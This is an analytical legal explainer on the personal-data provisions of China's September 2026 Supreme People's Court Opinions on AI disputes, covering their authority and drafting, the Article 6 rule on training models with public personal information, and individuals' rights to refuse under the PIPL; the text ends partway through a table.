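# Personal data in AI disputes under China's September 2026 Supreme People's Court Opinions

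## What did China's top court issue, and how binding is it?

The *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* (the Opinions) are guidance from the Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, to lower-court judges. The SPC published them on 7 September 2026 as document Fa Fa [2026] No. 10, and they took effect the same day. Their 24 articles cover topics including cloned voices, patents and car crashes. Nearly half touch on personal data, for instance when a developer trains a model on what people have posted about themselves, or when a chatbot generates a false claim that a real, named person committed a crime.

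China has no general AI law. The SPC acknowledges this in its announcement, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), and says the drafters' approach was to make full use of existing statutes. The preamble names eight, including the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general data protection statute. In 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026), a Legal Daily commentary, the law professor Sun Haoliang likewise interprets the document as adapting old rules to new settings rather than building a separate system. China may still pass an AI statute. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, called for faster work on one in July 2026, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin.

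Regulators wrote AI rules well before the SPC did. Professor Fang (方, 2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, recalls that rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022 and that rules on synthetic media and generative AI services followed. The lawyer Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that such rules require companies to file algorithms, assess security, and police and label content. These requirements don't determine when an injured person wins a lawsuit. In Fang's account, people harmed by AI often could neither enforce their rights nor establish who was responsible. Courts had also reached different results. One court found a provider not liable for an "AI hallucination" (a false statement by a model), while another held a provider liable over an invented criminal offence.

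Chinese courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, 25.6% more than the year before, according to *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026). These disputes are mostly about who owns or may sell data, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often individuals sue over their own information.

An older SPC document, 最高人民法院's *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), is easy to confuse with this one. It concerns the courts' own use of AI tools.

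### What the 24 articles cover

The Opinions have five parts. Articles 1 and 2 set out the guiding ideology and three principles: putting people first, supporting innovation and maintaining a minimum level of safety. Articles 3 to 11 cover torts, or civil wrongs for which a victim can claim compensation. Articles 12 to 16 cover intellectual property, and Articles 17 to 20 cover evidence, procedure and crime. Articles 21 to 24 cover how courts prevent disputes, guide one another and work with other bodies.

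The principles on personal data are in tension. Under Article 2, courts are to protect an individual's right to know about automated decisions and to have a choice in them, but also to balance rights against industrial development in an "inclusive and prudent" spirit and to tolerate failed experiments. In an interview with the state broadcaster, 央视新闻's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI law at Tsinghua University, recalled that the biggest argument during drafting was over whether rules would hold the technology back.

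The articles below bear on personal data. Where the table has a range, the article in question is one of those in the range.

| Article | Subject | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Basis of liability | Ordinary fault, unless a statute provides for presumed fault or liability without fault |
| 4 | Digital likenesses and cloned voices | A person can sue over a recognisable avatar or synthetic voice that someone made and used without consent; close relatives can sue over harm to the dead |
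| 5 | Exposure and spying | Using AI to work out someone's private details from public traces, in order to pry, violates privacy |
| 6 | Model training | Training on public personal information within a reasonable scope is generally no infringement, if the person has not expressly refused |
| 7 | Generated content | A provider that fails to act promptly on a valid notice is liable for the harm |
| 8 | Injunctions | A court can order users to stop, and providers to step in, before harm becomes irreparable |
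| Within 9–11 | Consumers | A business is liable for harm from unreasonable price differences that its algorithm sets |
| Within 12–16 | Technology contracts | How courts judge performance of contracts for AI technology |
| Within 12–16 | Use of data | Standards for using data, placed among the intellectual property rules |
| 17 | Fact-finding | Courts must guide the parties on what to prove and bring in technical help |
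| 20 | Crime | Existing criminal law applies to offences committed with AI |

The article on injunctions illustrates how little in the Opinions is new law. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026) reports that at the press conference, the SPC's Si Yanli gave the example of a victim whose face someone has put into a fake sexual story. The victim can ask for an order against the user and the AI provider if delay would cause irreparable damage. Shen notes that the Civil Code already had this kind of injunction. The SPC added guidance on using it in AI cases.

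The consumer article also builds on liability that courts already apply. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes the target as businesses that offer different prices or terms for the same goods without reasonable justification. Sellers usually need to profile customers to do this, which involves personal data. The articles on contracts and data use concern individuals less directly. 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a summary in the SPC's newspaper, People's Court Daily, links them to breach of contract and to intellectual property questions around training data. Judges will probably apply them in suits between companies, where personal information matters if one firm supplied data containing it to another.

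### Statutes, judicial interpretations and policy documents

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee passes statutes, and every court must apply them.

The SPC issues judicial interpretations under a power the legislature gave it to settle how statutes apply in trials. These interpretations have legal force, so a judge can base a judgment directly on them. The SPC must file each one with the Standing Committee within 30 days. Its 2021 provisions on facial recognition took this form and are numbered Fa Shi [2021] No. 15, where "Fa Shi" marks the series for judicial interpretations.

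The AI Opinions belong to a different series, "Fa Fa", and to a lower class of document, SPC policy documents. Susan Finder, a scholar of the Chinese courts, writes on her blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026), that a document with "opinions" (意见) in its title is generally a policy document. According to Zhao, such opinions create no new law but guide courts in applying existing law, and they carry "significant practical authority".

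The difference affects how a trial judge writes a judgment. Under the SPC's 2009 rules on citation, a civil judgment must cite statutes or judicial interpretations as its legal basis. A judge may use other official documents to support the reasoning, after checking that they are lawful and valid. The SPC's 2018 guidance on judicial reasoning expressly allows judges to draw on SPC adjudication documents that are not judicial interpretations. Suppose a woman sues a developer for including her public profile in a training set. The judge decides the case under the PIPL and the Civil Code and must cite their provisions in the judgment. The judge can use the factors in Article 6 of the Opinions to decide what the statutory term "reasonable scope" means in her case. If the Opinions conflict with a statute, the statute prevails.

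Lower courts cannot simply ignore the Opinions, whose authority comes more from the SPC's position than from the document's own rank. Appeal courts work from the same text, the SPC can order a retrial, and Article 22 calls for closer supervision and guidance of trials. A judge who departs from the Opinions needs a reason in the statute that will survive an appeal, so most judges will presumably follow them.

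Following the Opinions does not guarantee a company immunity from liability. Article 7 makes a provider's liability for generated content depend on a notice from the victim. Yet the SPC's adjudication committee, the senior judges who approved the text, said that courts might still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, under which a service provider that knew or should have known of a user's infringement and did nothing shares liability with the user. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in People's Court Daily, reports that remark. The Opinions have no article on this point, but courts can rely on the Civil Code alone. The Opinions also do not bind regulators, so a company that wins in court may still have to answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of data and online services.

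Finder suggests that the SPC chose the weaker form, a policy document, because it better suited a fast-moving subject. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, the SPC means judicial interpretations to stay in place for a long time, which makes them slow to draft. The official record is consistent with this explanation, since the drafters considered AI to be at an early stage and the courts' experience with it too thin to settle everything. Six months before the Opinions were published, MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026) reported that Li Jian, the chief judge of the SPC's intellectual property division, favoured caution and rules drawn from individual rulings.

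### How the SPC drafted the Opinions

The SPC set up a drafting group in 2025. Its Research Office led the work because the subject went beyond intellectual property. The Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property, contributed heavily. The group first reviewed policy documents, statutes, foreign legislation and case law, rulings in the SPC's case database, and the AI questions that judges had most often sent to the court's internal help service. It then sought views from local courts, industry, scholars and government departments.

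The drafters did not consult the general public on the AI Opinions. That is normal for a policy document, but the SPC often invites public comment on judicial interpretations. For example, it published a 90-article draft interpretation of the Company Law on 30 September 2025 and took comments until 20 October, according to an earlier post on Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor (2025). The drafters of the AI Opinions consulted the AI industry, among other groups, but people whose data is in training sets had no such chance to comment.

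Finder, in Supreme People's Court Monitor, thinks the SPC likely consulted the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office is the CAC, along with the propaganda department, the industry ministry, the market regulator and the intellectual property office. She bases this on annual intellectual property plans that make those bodies and the SPC jointly responsible for developing protection rules for AI. She also surmises that the SPC consulted the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. If she is right about the cyberspace body, the Opinions are less likely to clash outright with the CAC's rules, but there is no official confirmation that it was consulted. She also suspects that the SPC timed the release to fit Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda, though she notes that no official commentary said so.

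The draft then went to the adjudication committee, which reviewed it article by article. Finder presumes it went there rather than to the SPC's Party Group because it dealt with substantive law. The route matters a little to the Opinions' authority, since the same committee has to approve judicial interpretations.

人民法院报 reports that the committee changed the text. It had the drafters add protection for the dead to Article 4 and a separate article on crime, now Article 20. It also changed Article 17 to say that courts "should" help with fact-finding. On personal information, its members leaned towards the individual. They observed that judges had long struggled with the words "reasonable scope", and one member wanted the Opinions to make both AI companies and courts more careful with citizens' information. The committee also spoke of curbing the profit motive of developers and providers.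 This is in some tension with the worry about innovation that Shen remembers. The final text reflects both concerns, as Article 6 starts with a general permission to train and then attaches conditions.

The drafters could not agree on whether AI output can have copyright or whether developers may train on protected works without permission, so both questions stayed open. The SPC plans to address such gaps through two channels before it attempts a firmer rule.

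The first is the People's Court Case Database (人民法院案例库), a collection of reference cases that the SPC has reviewed. Judges search it for similar disputes and may use the reasoning, but they cannot cite a reference case as the legal basis of a judgment. Under Article 22 of the Opinions, courts are to make full use of the database. The second channel is the Court Answers Platform (法答网), an internal service where judges ask more senior colleagues legal questions. The SPC publishes some of the answers. Neither channel is limited to copyright, so a company that wants to know how far "reasonable scope" extends has reason to watch both.

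Courts also publish "typical cases" to educate judges and the public. The Beijing Internet Court released eight on AI in September 2025. National Law Review cautions that typical cases are not binding precedents, and that a case selected by a local court may have limited authority unless the SPC also designates it as typical.

### The two laws underneath, and their terms

The articles on personal data are based on two statutes. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, contains most of Chinese private law, including the rights to one's name, likeness, reputation and privacy and the general rules on compensation. The PIPL, in force since November 2021, governs how organisations and individuals handle other people's information. A claimant in an AI case will often rely on both.

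Article 4 of the PIPL defines *personal information* as recorded information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. This excludes anonymised information, but information counts as anonymised only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. A training set is still personal information if a company has replaced names with codes and kept the key.

*Private information*, a narrower category in the Civil Code, is information a person does not want others to know. The right to privacy protects it, along with private spaces, private activities and peace in one's private life. A doctor's published office number is personal information but hardly private. A patient's diagnosis is both, so the Civil Code's privacy rules apply first. The distinction explains Article 5 of the Opinions, which deals with people who use AI to uncover something private from public material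 such as phone numbers and social media accounts.

*Processing* includes collecting, storing, using, altering, transmitting, providing, publishing and deleting information. Scraping a web page, cleaning the text, training on it and producing an answer about a named person all count as processing.

A *handler* is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal information, close to what EU law calls a controller. When a contractor labels data on a client's instructions, the handler is the client, not the contractor. The Opinions mostly refer instead to developers, who build a model, providers, who offer it as a service, and users of that service. These terms do not correspond exactly to "handler". A developer that chooses its training data is a handler, but a business user who enters customer files into a chatbot may well be one too.

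A handler needs a lawful ground for what it does. Article 13 of the PIPL has seven:

1. The individual has consented.
2. The handler needs the information to conclude or perform a contract to which the individual is a party, or to manage staff under lawful workplace rules and collective contracts.
3. The handler needs it to carry out a legal duty.
4. The handler needs it to respond to a public health emergency, or to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency.
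5. The handler is reporting news or scrutinising public affairs in the public interest, and stays within a reasonable scope.
6. The individual has made the information public, or someone has otherwise lawfully done so, and the handler stays within a reasonable scope.
7. Another law or administrative regulation allows the processing.

A handler needs only one ground, so it does not need consent if it can rely on any of grounds 2 to 7. The PIPL has no equivalent of the EU's "legitimate interests" ground, which lets a company process data for its own purposes unless the individual's interests outweigh them. A developer that scrapes the open web has no contract with the millions of people whose details it collects and cannot realistically ask them all for consent, so it must rely almost entirely on ground 6. Article 6 of the Opinions gives the SPC's guidance on how far that ground extends.

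## When may a developer train a model on public personal information?

Under Article 6 of the Opinions, a developer may generally train a model on public personal information without asking for consent, as long as it stays within a reasonable scope and the individual has not expressly refused. However, if the processing has a significant impact on the individual's rights and interests, the developer must obtain consent as the law requires. The article also lists factors for judges to weigh in deciding what scope is reasonable.

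The SPC had practical reasons for starting with a permission. Large training sets inevitably include some lawfully public personal information, as 人民法院报 noted the day after the release. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the SPC's Research Office, described the article as a balance between personal information rights and the growth of the AI industry, 刘 reports. Zhou, Si Yanli and other drafters published a commentary online on the day of the release, according to 安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. The drafters thought that requiring consent in every case would create huge technical and commercial obstacles and might hold the industry back, according to a summary of the commentary by the intellectual property lawyer 游 (2026), in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*.

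### The conditions in Article 6

Article 6 applies to processing "for AI model training", which should cover scraping and cleaning data as well as the training run. The SPC's official text does not distinguish between training a model from scratch and fine-tuning one. Article 6 does not cover what the model generates, which is the subject of Article 7. It also does not clearly cover a chatbot that searches the web while answering a question, because the search does not train a model. If Article 6 does not apply, the company running the search would have to rely directly on Article 27 of the PIPL.

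The rule for voices is stricter. Under Article 4, a person can sue anyone who used their voice as training material without consent and produced a recognisable synthetic copy, unless a statute provides otherwise. The article has no express exception for recordings that the speaker posted online.

The individual must have made the information public, or someone else, such as a government body or a news outlet, must have done so lawfully. Article 6 does not define "public". A web page that anyone can open clearly counts, but the Opinions don't settle whether a profile visible only to logged-in users or a chat group with 400 members does.

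The individual must also not have expressly refused. This makes the system opt-out, so a person who says nothing has not refused, even if they don't know their information was scraped. How a person can refuse, and how a refusal affects a finished model, are separate, difficult questions.

If the developer meets these conditions, a court will "generally" (一般) find no infringement. "Generally" makes this a starting presumption rather than an immunity.

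In practice, the word "generally" probably adds little on its own. A judge must base the judgment on a statute, so the word gives no ground for holding a developer liable if it has met every condition of PIPL Article 27. It does leave room for liability for other breaches, such as poor security for data that the developer was entitled to collect. Article 6 also concerns only rights in personal information, so a developer that satisfies it can still be held liable over privacy, reputation or copyright.

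### What the statutes already provided

Most of the rules on this question come from two older statutes. Under Article 1036(2) of the Civil Code, a person who reasonably processes public information is not civilly liable. Articles 13(6) and 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) provide a lawful ground for such processing.

| | Civil Code, Article 1036(2) | PIPL, Articles 13(6) and 27 | Opinions, Article 6 |
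|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Any processing | Any processing | Processing to train an AI model |
| Information | Published by the individual or otherwise lawfully public | The same | The same |
| Limit | The processing must be reasonable | The processing must stay within a reasonable scope | The same as the PIPL, with factors for judging it |
| Express refusal | Removes the protection | Removes the exemption from consent | Removes the general permission |
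| Effect on the individual | No protection if the processing harms the person's major interests | Consent needed if the processing has a significant impact on the person's rights and interests | The same as the PIPL |
| Result | No civil liability | Lawful without consent | Generally no infringement |

游 therefore treats the basic rule as already part of the PIPL. Sun Haoliang, in 法治日报, puts more emphasis on how the SPC adapted Article 27 into a layered rule for model training. Both descriptions are fair. The PIPL already contained the refusal rule and the consent exception, and the Opinions add the list of factors and confirm that the exemption can cover training.

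That confirmation matters because in 2024 the Renmin University law professor Zhang Xinbao, in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, still thought that training needed either a generous reading of the PIPL or a special exception to it. A claimant can no longer expect to win simply by arguing that training is a different kind of activity from those the legislature had in mind. The claimant has to argue about the scope of the particular processing, its effect, or the person's refusal.

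The SPC did not extend the same permission to copyrighted works. 安 sets out the two positions recorded in the drafters' commentary. Supporters of free use compared training to human learning and pointed to the cost of getting licences from a huge number of scattered owners. Opponents replied that models sometimes reproduce works or compete with them, that training takes too many forms for a single rule, and that the existing list of permitted uses in copyright law cannot accommodate it. The drafters accepted much the same argument about cost for personal information. The outcomes probably differ because the PIPL already had an exemption for public information, which the SPC only had to apply. For a blog post, Article 6 may therefore allow a developer to process the author's name and biography while leaving open whether it may copy the text.

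### "Major interests" and "significant impact"

The Civil Code and the PIPL limit the exemption in different words. Under the Code, a developer loses its protection if the processing *harms* the individual's *major interests* (重大利益). Under the PIPL, it needs consent if the processing has a *significant impact* (重大影响) on the individual's rights and interests.

On an ordinary reading, the PIPL's exception is wider, because an impact need not be harmful and the interest affected need not be a major one. Suppose a company scrapes professional profiles to train a model that ranks job applicants. An applicant who gets a high score and a job has felt a significant impact, but it would be odd to say that the company harmed her major interests. The company may have needed her consent under the PIPL even though the Code's exception doesn't apply. It is hard to imagine processing that harms someone's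 major interests without having a significant impact on them.

The two tests also differ in timing. A court applying the Code can look back at what happened, while a developer applying the PIPL has to judge the impact before training starts, because consent is of little use afterwards. Article 6 follows the PIPL's wording, so developers should plan around that test. Article 6 doesn't remove the Code's exception, so a claimant can still plead it.

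Neither statute defines its phrase. The PIPL also uses "significant impact" for automated decisions that an individual may ask a company to explain, which suggests consequences on the scale of a refused loan or job. Training alone rarely has such consequences for a particular person. They usually come when someone uses the model. Article 6 doesn't specify whether a judge should consider the training run by itself or the model's intended use. The second reading seems better, because otherwise the exception would hardly ever apply, and a developer building a hiring tool knows its purpose from the start.

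### How judges should measure a reasonable scope

Article 6 lists purpose and necessity, the nature of the information, and the context in which the individual published it. The list is not exhaustive, so a judge may consider other factors.

To assess purpose and necessity, the judge asks why the developer processed the information and whether the processing was necessary and appropriate for the model's function. For example, a model that summarises court rulings has to learn legal reasoning, which it can do without the parties' home addresses, so a developer would have trouble justifying keeping them. The PIPL has a similar general rule that handlers may collect only the minimum information their purpose requires.

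In *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, Wang Wanqing (2026) defends developers by pointing to the purpose of training. Machine learning, Wang argues, looks for statistical patterns in large amounts of data and does not try to discover connections between individuals. Developers usually mask identifying details first, which makes it much harder to link what the model learns to a particular person. The argument about purpose is reasonable, but it is harder for a developer to rely on if it left names in the data, because a model that needs only the patterns probably doesn't need the names.

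The next factor is the type of information, its sensitivity and its potential effect on the individual. 游 counts names, published CVs, public social media posts and public work details as relatively low-risk, and faces, medical information and records of someone's movements as high-risk. According to the drafters' commentary, as 游 summarises it, a developer owes more care when it processes sensitive information, even if that information is already public, and courts should assess the risk case by case. Whether the PIPL requires separate consent for such data in any event is part of a broader dispute about sensitive information.

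The effect on the individual therefore matters twice under Article 6, as a factor in judging reasonable scope and as the trigger for the consent exception. Processing beyond a reasonable scope loses the exemption, which normally leaves consent as the only ground for a developer scraping strangers' data. A judge who finds the effect serious can reach the same result on either basis.

To assess context, the judge considers the setting in which the individual published the information and the uses they could reasonably expect. The drafters' example, again in 游's summary, is a platform that tells its users it won't train AI on their posts and then does so, which may exceed a reasonable scope. 游 infers that a platform that warned its users would be within the scope, but doubts that a general clause in a privacy policy would be enough for sensitive information. Even for ordinary information, the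 inference is stronger for the platform than for an outside developer, because a user who accepts that a social network will train on her posts has not necessarily accepted that every other company will.

The date of publication may also matter. Someone who started a blog in 2009 could expect search engines to index it but would hardly have expected language models to train on it, while someone who posts in 2026 has probably heard of AI training. If courts take that awareness into account, newer posts will have less protection than older ones, and the reasonable scope will grow as scraping becomes more common. The 2009 blogger could at least point to Article 6, which refers to the context at the time of publication.

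This factor is less helpful when someone else published the information. A person named in an official notice, for example, didn't choose the setting or the audience. For disclosures required by law, Wang describes a different approach in Chinese scholarship, which requires the later use to be consistent with the purpose of the disclosure. Article 6 doesn't mention that test, but its open list allows a judge to use it.

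### Three illustrations

The cases below are invented, and the results are estimates of how a court would probably apply Article 6.

A developer scrapes a professor's university web page to train a general language model. The page gives her name, title, office email address, research interests and publications. She or her employer put it up so that strangers could learn about her work, and the information is not sensitive. Information about who wrote what has some use in training a model that answers questions about research. Unless she has refused, this use is probably within a reasonable scope. Although the page would be just as public, the answer could change if the developer used her photograph to train a face recognition system, which involves biometric data, or used the page to train a model that scores academics for promotion, which could have a significant impact on her career.

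A man with a chronic illness describes his symptoms, medication and hospital visits on an open forum under a nickname. Even under a nickname, the posts are personal information if the details are enough to identify him. He published them himself, which satisfies the condition that the information be lawfully public. But they concern his health and he was writing to other patients, which both count against a developer that trains on them. A developer of a medical chatbot can plausibly argue that it needs to learn how patients describe symptoms, but it will find it harder to show that it needed the name of his hospital and the dates of his appointments. If the forum had promised not to allow AI training, that would also count against the developer. A developer that relied on Article 6 alone would be taking a considerable risk. It would be safer to obtain separate consent or to anonymise the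 posts so thoroughly that nobody could identify him.

*A leaked customer file.* Someone steals a retailer's customer list, other people repost it on several websites, and a crawler collects a copy. Neither the customers nor anyone acting lawfully made the file public, so Article 6 does not apply and the judge never reaches the factors. This is true however many sites carry the file, however harmless the individual entries are, and whether or not any customer has objected. A developer may be able to train on a newspaper's lawful report of the leak, but that report does not make the file itself lawfully public. A crawler cannot easily tell a leaked list from a legitimate directory. Whether the developer was at fault for failing to notice is a question of liability and proof.

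### The dispute over scraping for general-purpose models

Article 6 of the Opinions only partly supports many companies' assumption that the law probably allows them to train on data they can reach, scrape and clean on the open internet. Scholars disagree about how much of that assumption it should support. *AI训练能否直接使用公开互联网数据？* (朱 and 吕, 2026) described the assumption three months before the SPC published the Opinions.

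Zhang favours a broad permission, arguing that the law should encourage innovation and that courts and regulators should relax the PIPL somewhat at the training stage. For public information, they can do so by reading the *purpose of publication* broadly enough to include training. Zhang would still require consent for information that is not public. Providers would also have to meet strict security duties, and individuals would keep their claims, although Zhang concedes that technical limits will sometimes prevent those claims from succeeding.

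Wang starts from a similar position. Wang argues that people who publish their own information accept the foreseeable risks, including training, because a rational adult knows that a public post is easy to copy and hard to control. For information that the law required someone to disclose, Wang admits that training may depart from the original purpose, such as public scrutiny, but thinks a general-purpose model fits that purpose indirectly because it serves many public goals. Wang thinks specialised models, which usually build on general ones, also qualify.

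The first argument is the stronger of the two because it fits the wording of Article 6, which refers to the uses a person could reasonably expect. But it treats awareness of a risk as acceptance of it. People know that strangers can photograph them in the street, yet they haven't agreed to appear in an advertisement. Wang's own paper later includes a similar objection, that machine learning changes the purpose, scope and method of processing, so the context of the original disclosure may no longer apply. If that is right, the context factor should often count against the developer.

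The argument from many public goals is too broad, because almost any commercial product benefits some part of the public. If an indirect benefit is enough, and the justification for general models also covers specialised ones, it is hard to think of a model that would fail the test. Zhang's generous reading could have the same result unless courts set a limit.

Another problem Wang identifies with an open approach is that it leaves the limits on scraping unclear, partly because platforms have claims of their own. In a case Tencent brought against Beijing Lianyun Tianxia, a technology company, the court held that Tencent had a competitive interest in the body of data on its messaging service WeChat, even if it had no rights in individual items. The defendant had collected data about its own users and the people they chatted with, and the court found unfair competition. Private chats are not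 public information, so the ruling doesn't test Article 6, but it shows that a developer can face a claim from the platform as well as from the individuals. Wang therefore recommends that developers who depend heavily on one platform's data buy access to it.

Individuals also have little control. People cannot easily keep track of everything that they, the government and the press have published about them, let alone find out which developers have used it, so the right to refuse is mostly theoretical. Wang cites a July 2025 complaint in which a user said that WeChat's AI search had produced a "personal résumé" from the user's name. Tencent replied that the feature used only public information. The complaint illustrates well how it feels to lose control of public information, but it is weaker evidence about training, because a search tool can assemble a profile from live web pages without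 any model having trained on them.

A model can also bring scattered information together. Wang notes complaints that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reproduced people's past blog and social media posts, each of which may have been harmless where it first appeared. This is a reason to consider potential effects at the training stage, as Article 6 allows, rather than leave every problem to the rules on output.

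The SPC's adjudication committee adopted neither scholar's position. According to 人民法院报, the member who called for more care with citizens' information wanted the Opinions to supply clearer working rules. Article 6 does this only in part, since it lists factors for a judge to consider but not how much weight to give each one.

Commentators since the release have divided along similar lines. Sun, in 法治日报, places training on public personal information among the questions with a clear legal basis, unlike copyright, on which the SPC held back. The lawyer 游 accepts that Article 6 gives developers an opening for low-risk information but thinks the law on public faces and voices remains unresolved. 游 expects developers to respond by continuing to keep their training data secret. If they do, the new permission won't help with the problem of control that Wang describes, because people cannot refuse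 a use they don't know about.

### Can purpose limit a model that has no single function?

The purpose factor works well for a narrow model. If a company trains a system to read X-ray reports, a judge can ask what each category of data contributed to that task. The factor is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer can say that its function is to answer questions about anything, and almost any text helps with that.

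The result depends on whether the judge applies the necessity test to one person's information or to all the personal information on the web. A model trained on billions of pages would work just as well without any one person's blog, so a judge who considered each person separately would never find the information necessary, and nearly all training on personal information would be forbidden. Removing all personal information would damage the model, so if the judge considered it as a whole, it would always be necessary and the test would forbid almost nothing.

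The drafters cannot have intended the first result, given their concern about the cost of obtaining consent. The second would make "necessity" meaningless. A workable test has to fall between the two and apply to categories of data. A judge could ask what a particular source or type of detail adds to the model, and whether the developer could have got much the same benefit from a less identifying version. Unlike lists of private telephone numbers, published interviews with politicians would pass fairly easily, because a model needs data on who said what to answer questions about public affairs. A developer could support its case with evidence from its own filtering, such as a comparison between a model trained on masked data and one trained on the original.

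Article 2 of the Opinions offers some support for this. It directs courts to distinguish general from specialised models when they divide responsibility, and to consider differences in how the models work, how far their risks spread and how much control the parties have. This distinction doesn't exempt developers of general models from the purpose test. If anything, the wider range of possible uses gives a judge more reason to look closely at potential effects.

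Another weakness of stated purposes is that a model trained for one purpose can be used for another. 游 gives the example of photographs of faces. A developer might train on public photographs to learn what human faces look like in general, or to generate new expressions for a particular named person, which carries more legal risk. A capable model trained for the first purpose could easily be used for the second, and often only an output filter prevents this. 游 mentions a leading Chinese video model that freely generated likenesses of Hollywood stars on its first day but blocked them on the second, after film companies protested. The change restricted what users could generate, and it seems unlikely that anyone had retrained the model overnight.

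The purpose and necessity factors can probably exclude data that a general-purpose model plainly does not need, but they will do little to limit the rest. For ordinary posts and profiles, courts will have to rely mainly on the sensitivity of the information and the context in which it was published. A court that wants to give purpose more weight could treat output filters and the removal of identifying details as evidence of the developer's actual purpose.

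The commentaries by Sun and 游 cite no judgment that applies Article 6, but they appeared within weeks of the Opinions' release, when it was early to expect one. The Opinions took effect immediately, so judges could apply the article to pending cases, but an ordinary civil case can take six months at first instance and longer if either side appeals. Until courts publish decisions, developers have the statutory wording, the factors and the drafters' few examples to go on.

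## How can a person refuse, and what happens to a model already trained?

The surest way to refuse is to write to the developer directly. An express refusal is decisive under Article 6 of the Opinions, but neither that article nor Article 27 of the PIPL prescribes a form for it. If the refusal arrives before training, the developer can delete the data and train without it. After training, nobody can reliably remove one person's details from a model, and the PIPL's rule for data that is technically difficult to delete is poorly suited to models.

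### What counts as an express refusal

Both texts use the word 明确, meaning clear or explicit. Neither requires the person to give a reason, fill in a form or even address the developer. According to 游's summary of their commentary, the drafters don't list accepted methods either, but they ask courts to respect the individual's real wishes when assessing the risks of using sensitive public information. This supports giving more weight to what a person meant than to whether they used the right channel, though the remark concerns only sensitive data.

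A refusal sent directly to the data handler has the best legal support. Article 44 of the PIPL gives individuals a right to refuse processing, and Article 50 requires handlers to provide a convenient way to make requests. Case law from before the PIPL took effect is divided. The Suzhou Intermediate People's Court accepted a data company's republication of court judgments naming the claimant, but held the company liable for keeping them online after the claimant asked for their removal. The Beijing Fourth Intermediate People's Court ruled for the company in a similar dispute in 2021. The Suzhou approach fits the PIPL better, because Article 27 attaches no public-interest exception to a refusal. A useful message would list the pages concerned, since a name alone may match thousands of people.

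An account setting is just as clear, but only to the company that runs the account. If a user switches off AI training on a social network, an outside crawler can't see that. Such settings vary widely among Chinese chatbot apps. Researchers at the Guangzhou newspaper 南方都市报 tested several apps in late May 2026 for *你发给AI看手相的图，都默认投喂模型了吗？* (2026). Doubao and DeepSeek trained on users' inputs by default but had a switch to stop it, while Yuanbao left training off until the user turned it on. Qianwen users had to contact the provider to opt out, and Wenxin and Kimi offered no way to do so. Official guidance recommends that the switch be no more than four clicks from the main screen. These settings cover what people type or upload to the apps, which is mostly not public, so they don't count as a refusal under Article 6 for public posts elsewhere.

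The platform's promise in the drafters' example works differently, because it limits the reasonable scope even for users who never refused anything.

A person might instead write on their own page that nobody may use it to train AI. This refusal is explicit, and Article 27 does not rule it out, but neither the Opinions nor 游's summary of the commentary endorses it. The crawler downloads the refusal with the rest of the page, and a language model can now find such sentences at little expense, which weakens a developer's argument that it never saw the sentence among billions of pages. A more serious limitation is that copies of the text elsewhere do not carry the notice, and it may not cover what a newspaper or employer has lawfully published about the same person.

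Websites can also give crawlers instructions, usually in a file called robots.txt. In 2014 a Beijing court treated the robots.txt protocol as an industry norm in a dispute between the search companies Baidu and Qihoo 360, but the case was about unfair competition. The site's operator writes the file, so it expresses an individual's refusal only if the individual runs the site. A platform may block crawlers simply because it wants to sell the data itself. A newer standard, which OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have said they will adopt, has the same limitation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI、谷歌、微软和Anthropic联手推行AI数据抓取退出标准* (2026), it lets publishers declare their preferences on AI training to several companies at once. None of the four companies is Chinese. A Chinese court could still treat a developer's disregard of a site's instructions as evidence that the developer went beyond a reasonable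 scope.

Chinese residents have a stronger right to object on paper than EU residents, but the EU's procedure for objecting is more developed. Developers in the EU usually rely on "legitimate interests", a balancing ground that the PIPL lacks. Under Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the developer must stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. The Chinese rule requires no grounds and gives the developer no such override. In practice, though, EU regulators have pushed companies to make objecting easier. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, said in December 2024 that an unconditional opt-out could help a developer pass the balancing test. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram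 posts; Meta had given users a way to object. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to add an unconditional right to object to AI training to the GDPR, and the Board issued guidelines on scraping for generative AI in July 2026, as 植德律师事务所 notes.

### Why people rarely know, and what they can ask

Article 17 of the PIPL requires a handler to tell individuals who it is, what it will do with their information and how to exercise their rights, and makes no exception for public information. But a handler can give this notice by publishing its processing rules. A developer that scrapes the web will normally publish them on its own site, which the people affected have no reason to visit. Many developers also start from existing collections such as Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, so a person's own website may have no record of the developer's crawler.

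Articles 44 to 50 of the PIPL offer a way to find out, provided the person already suspects a particular company.

| PIPL article | What it provides | Possible use against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | A right to know about processing, decide on it, and restrict or refuse it | Supports a refusal under Article 27 |
| 45 | A right to consult and copy one's information, and to transfer it under conditions that the CAC sets | Ask whether the training data includes one's details |
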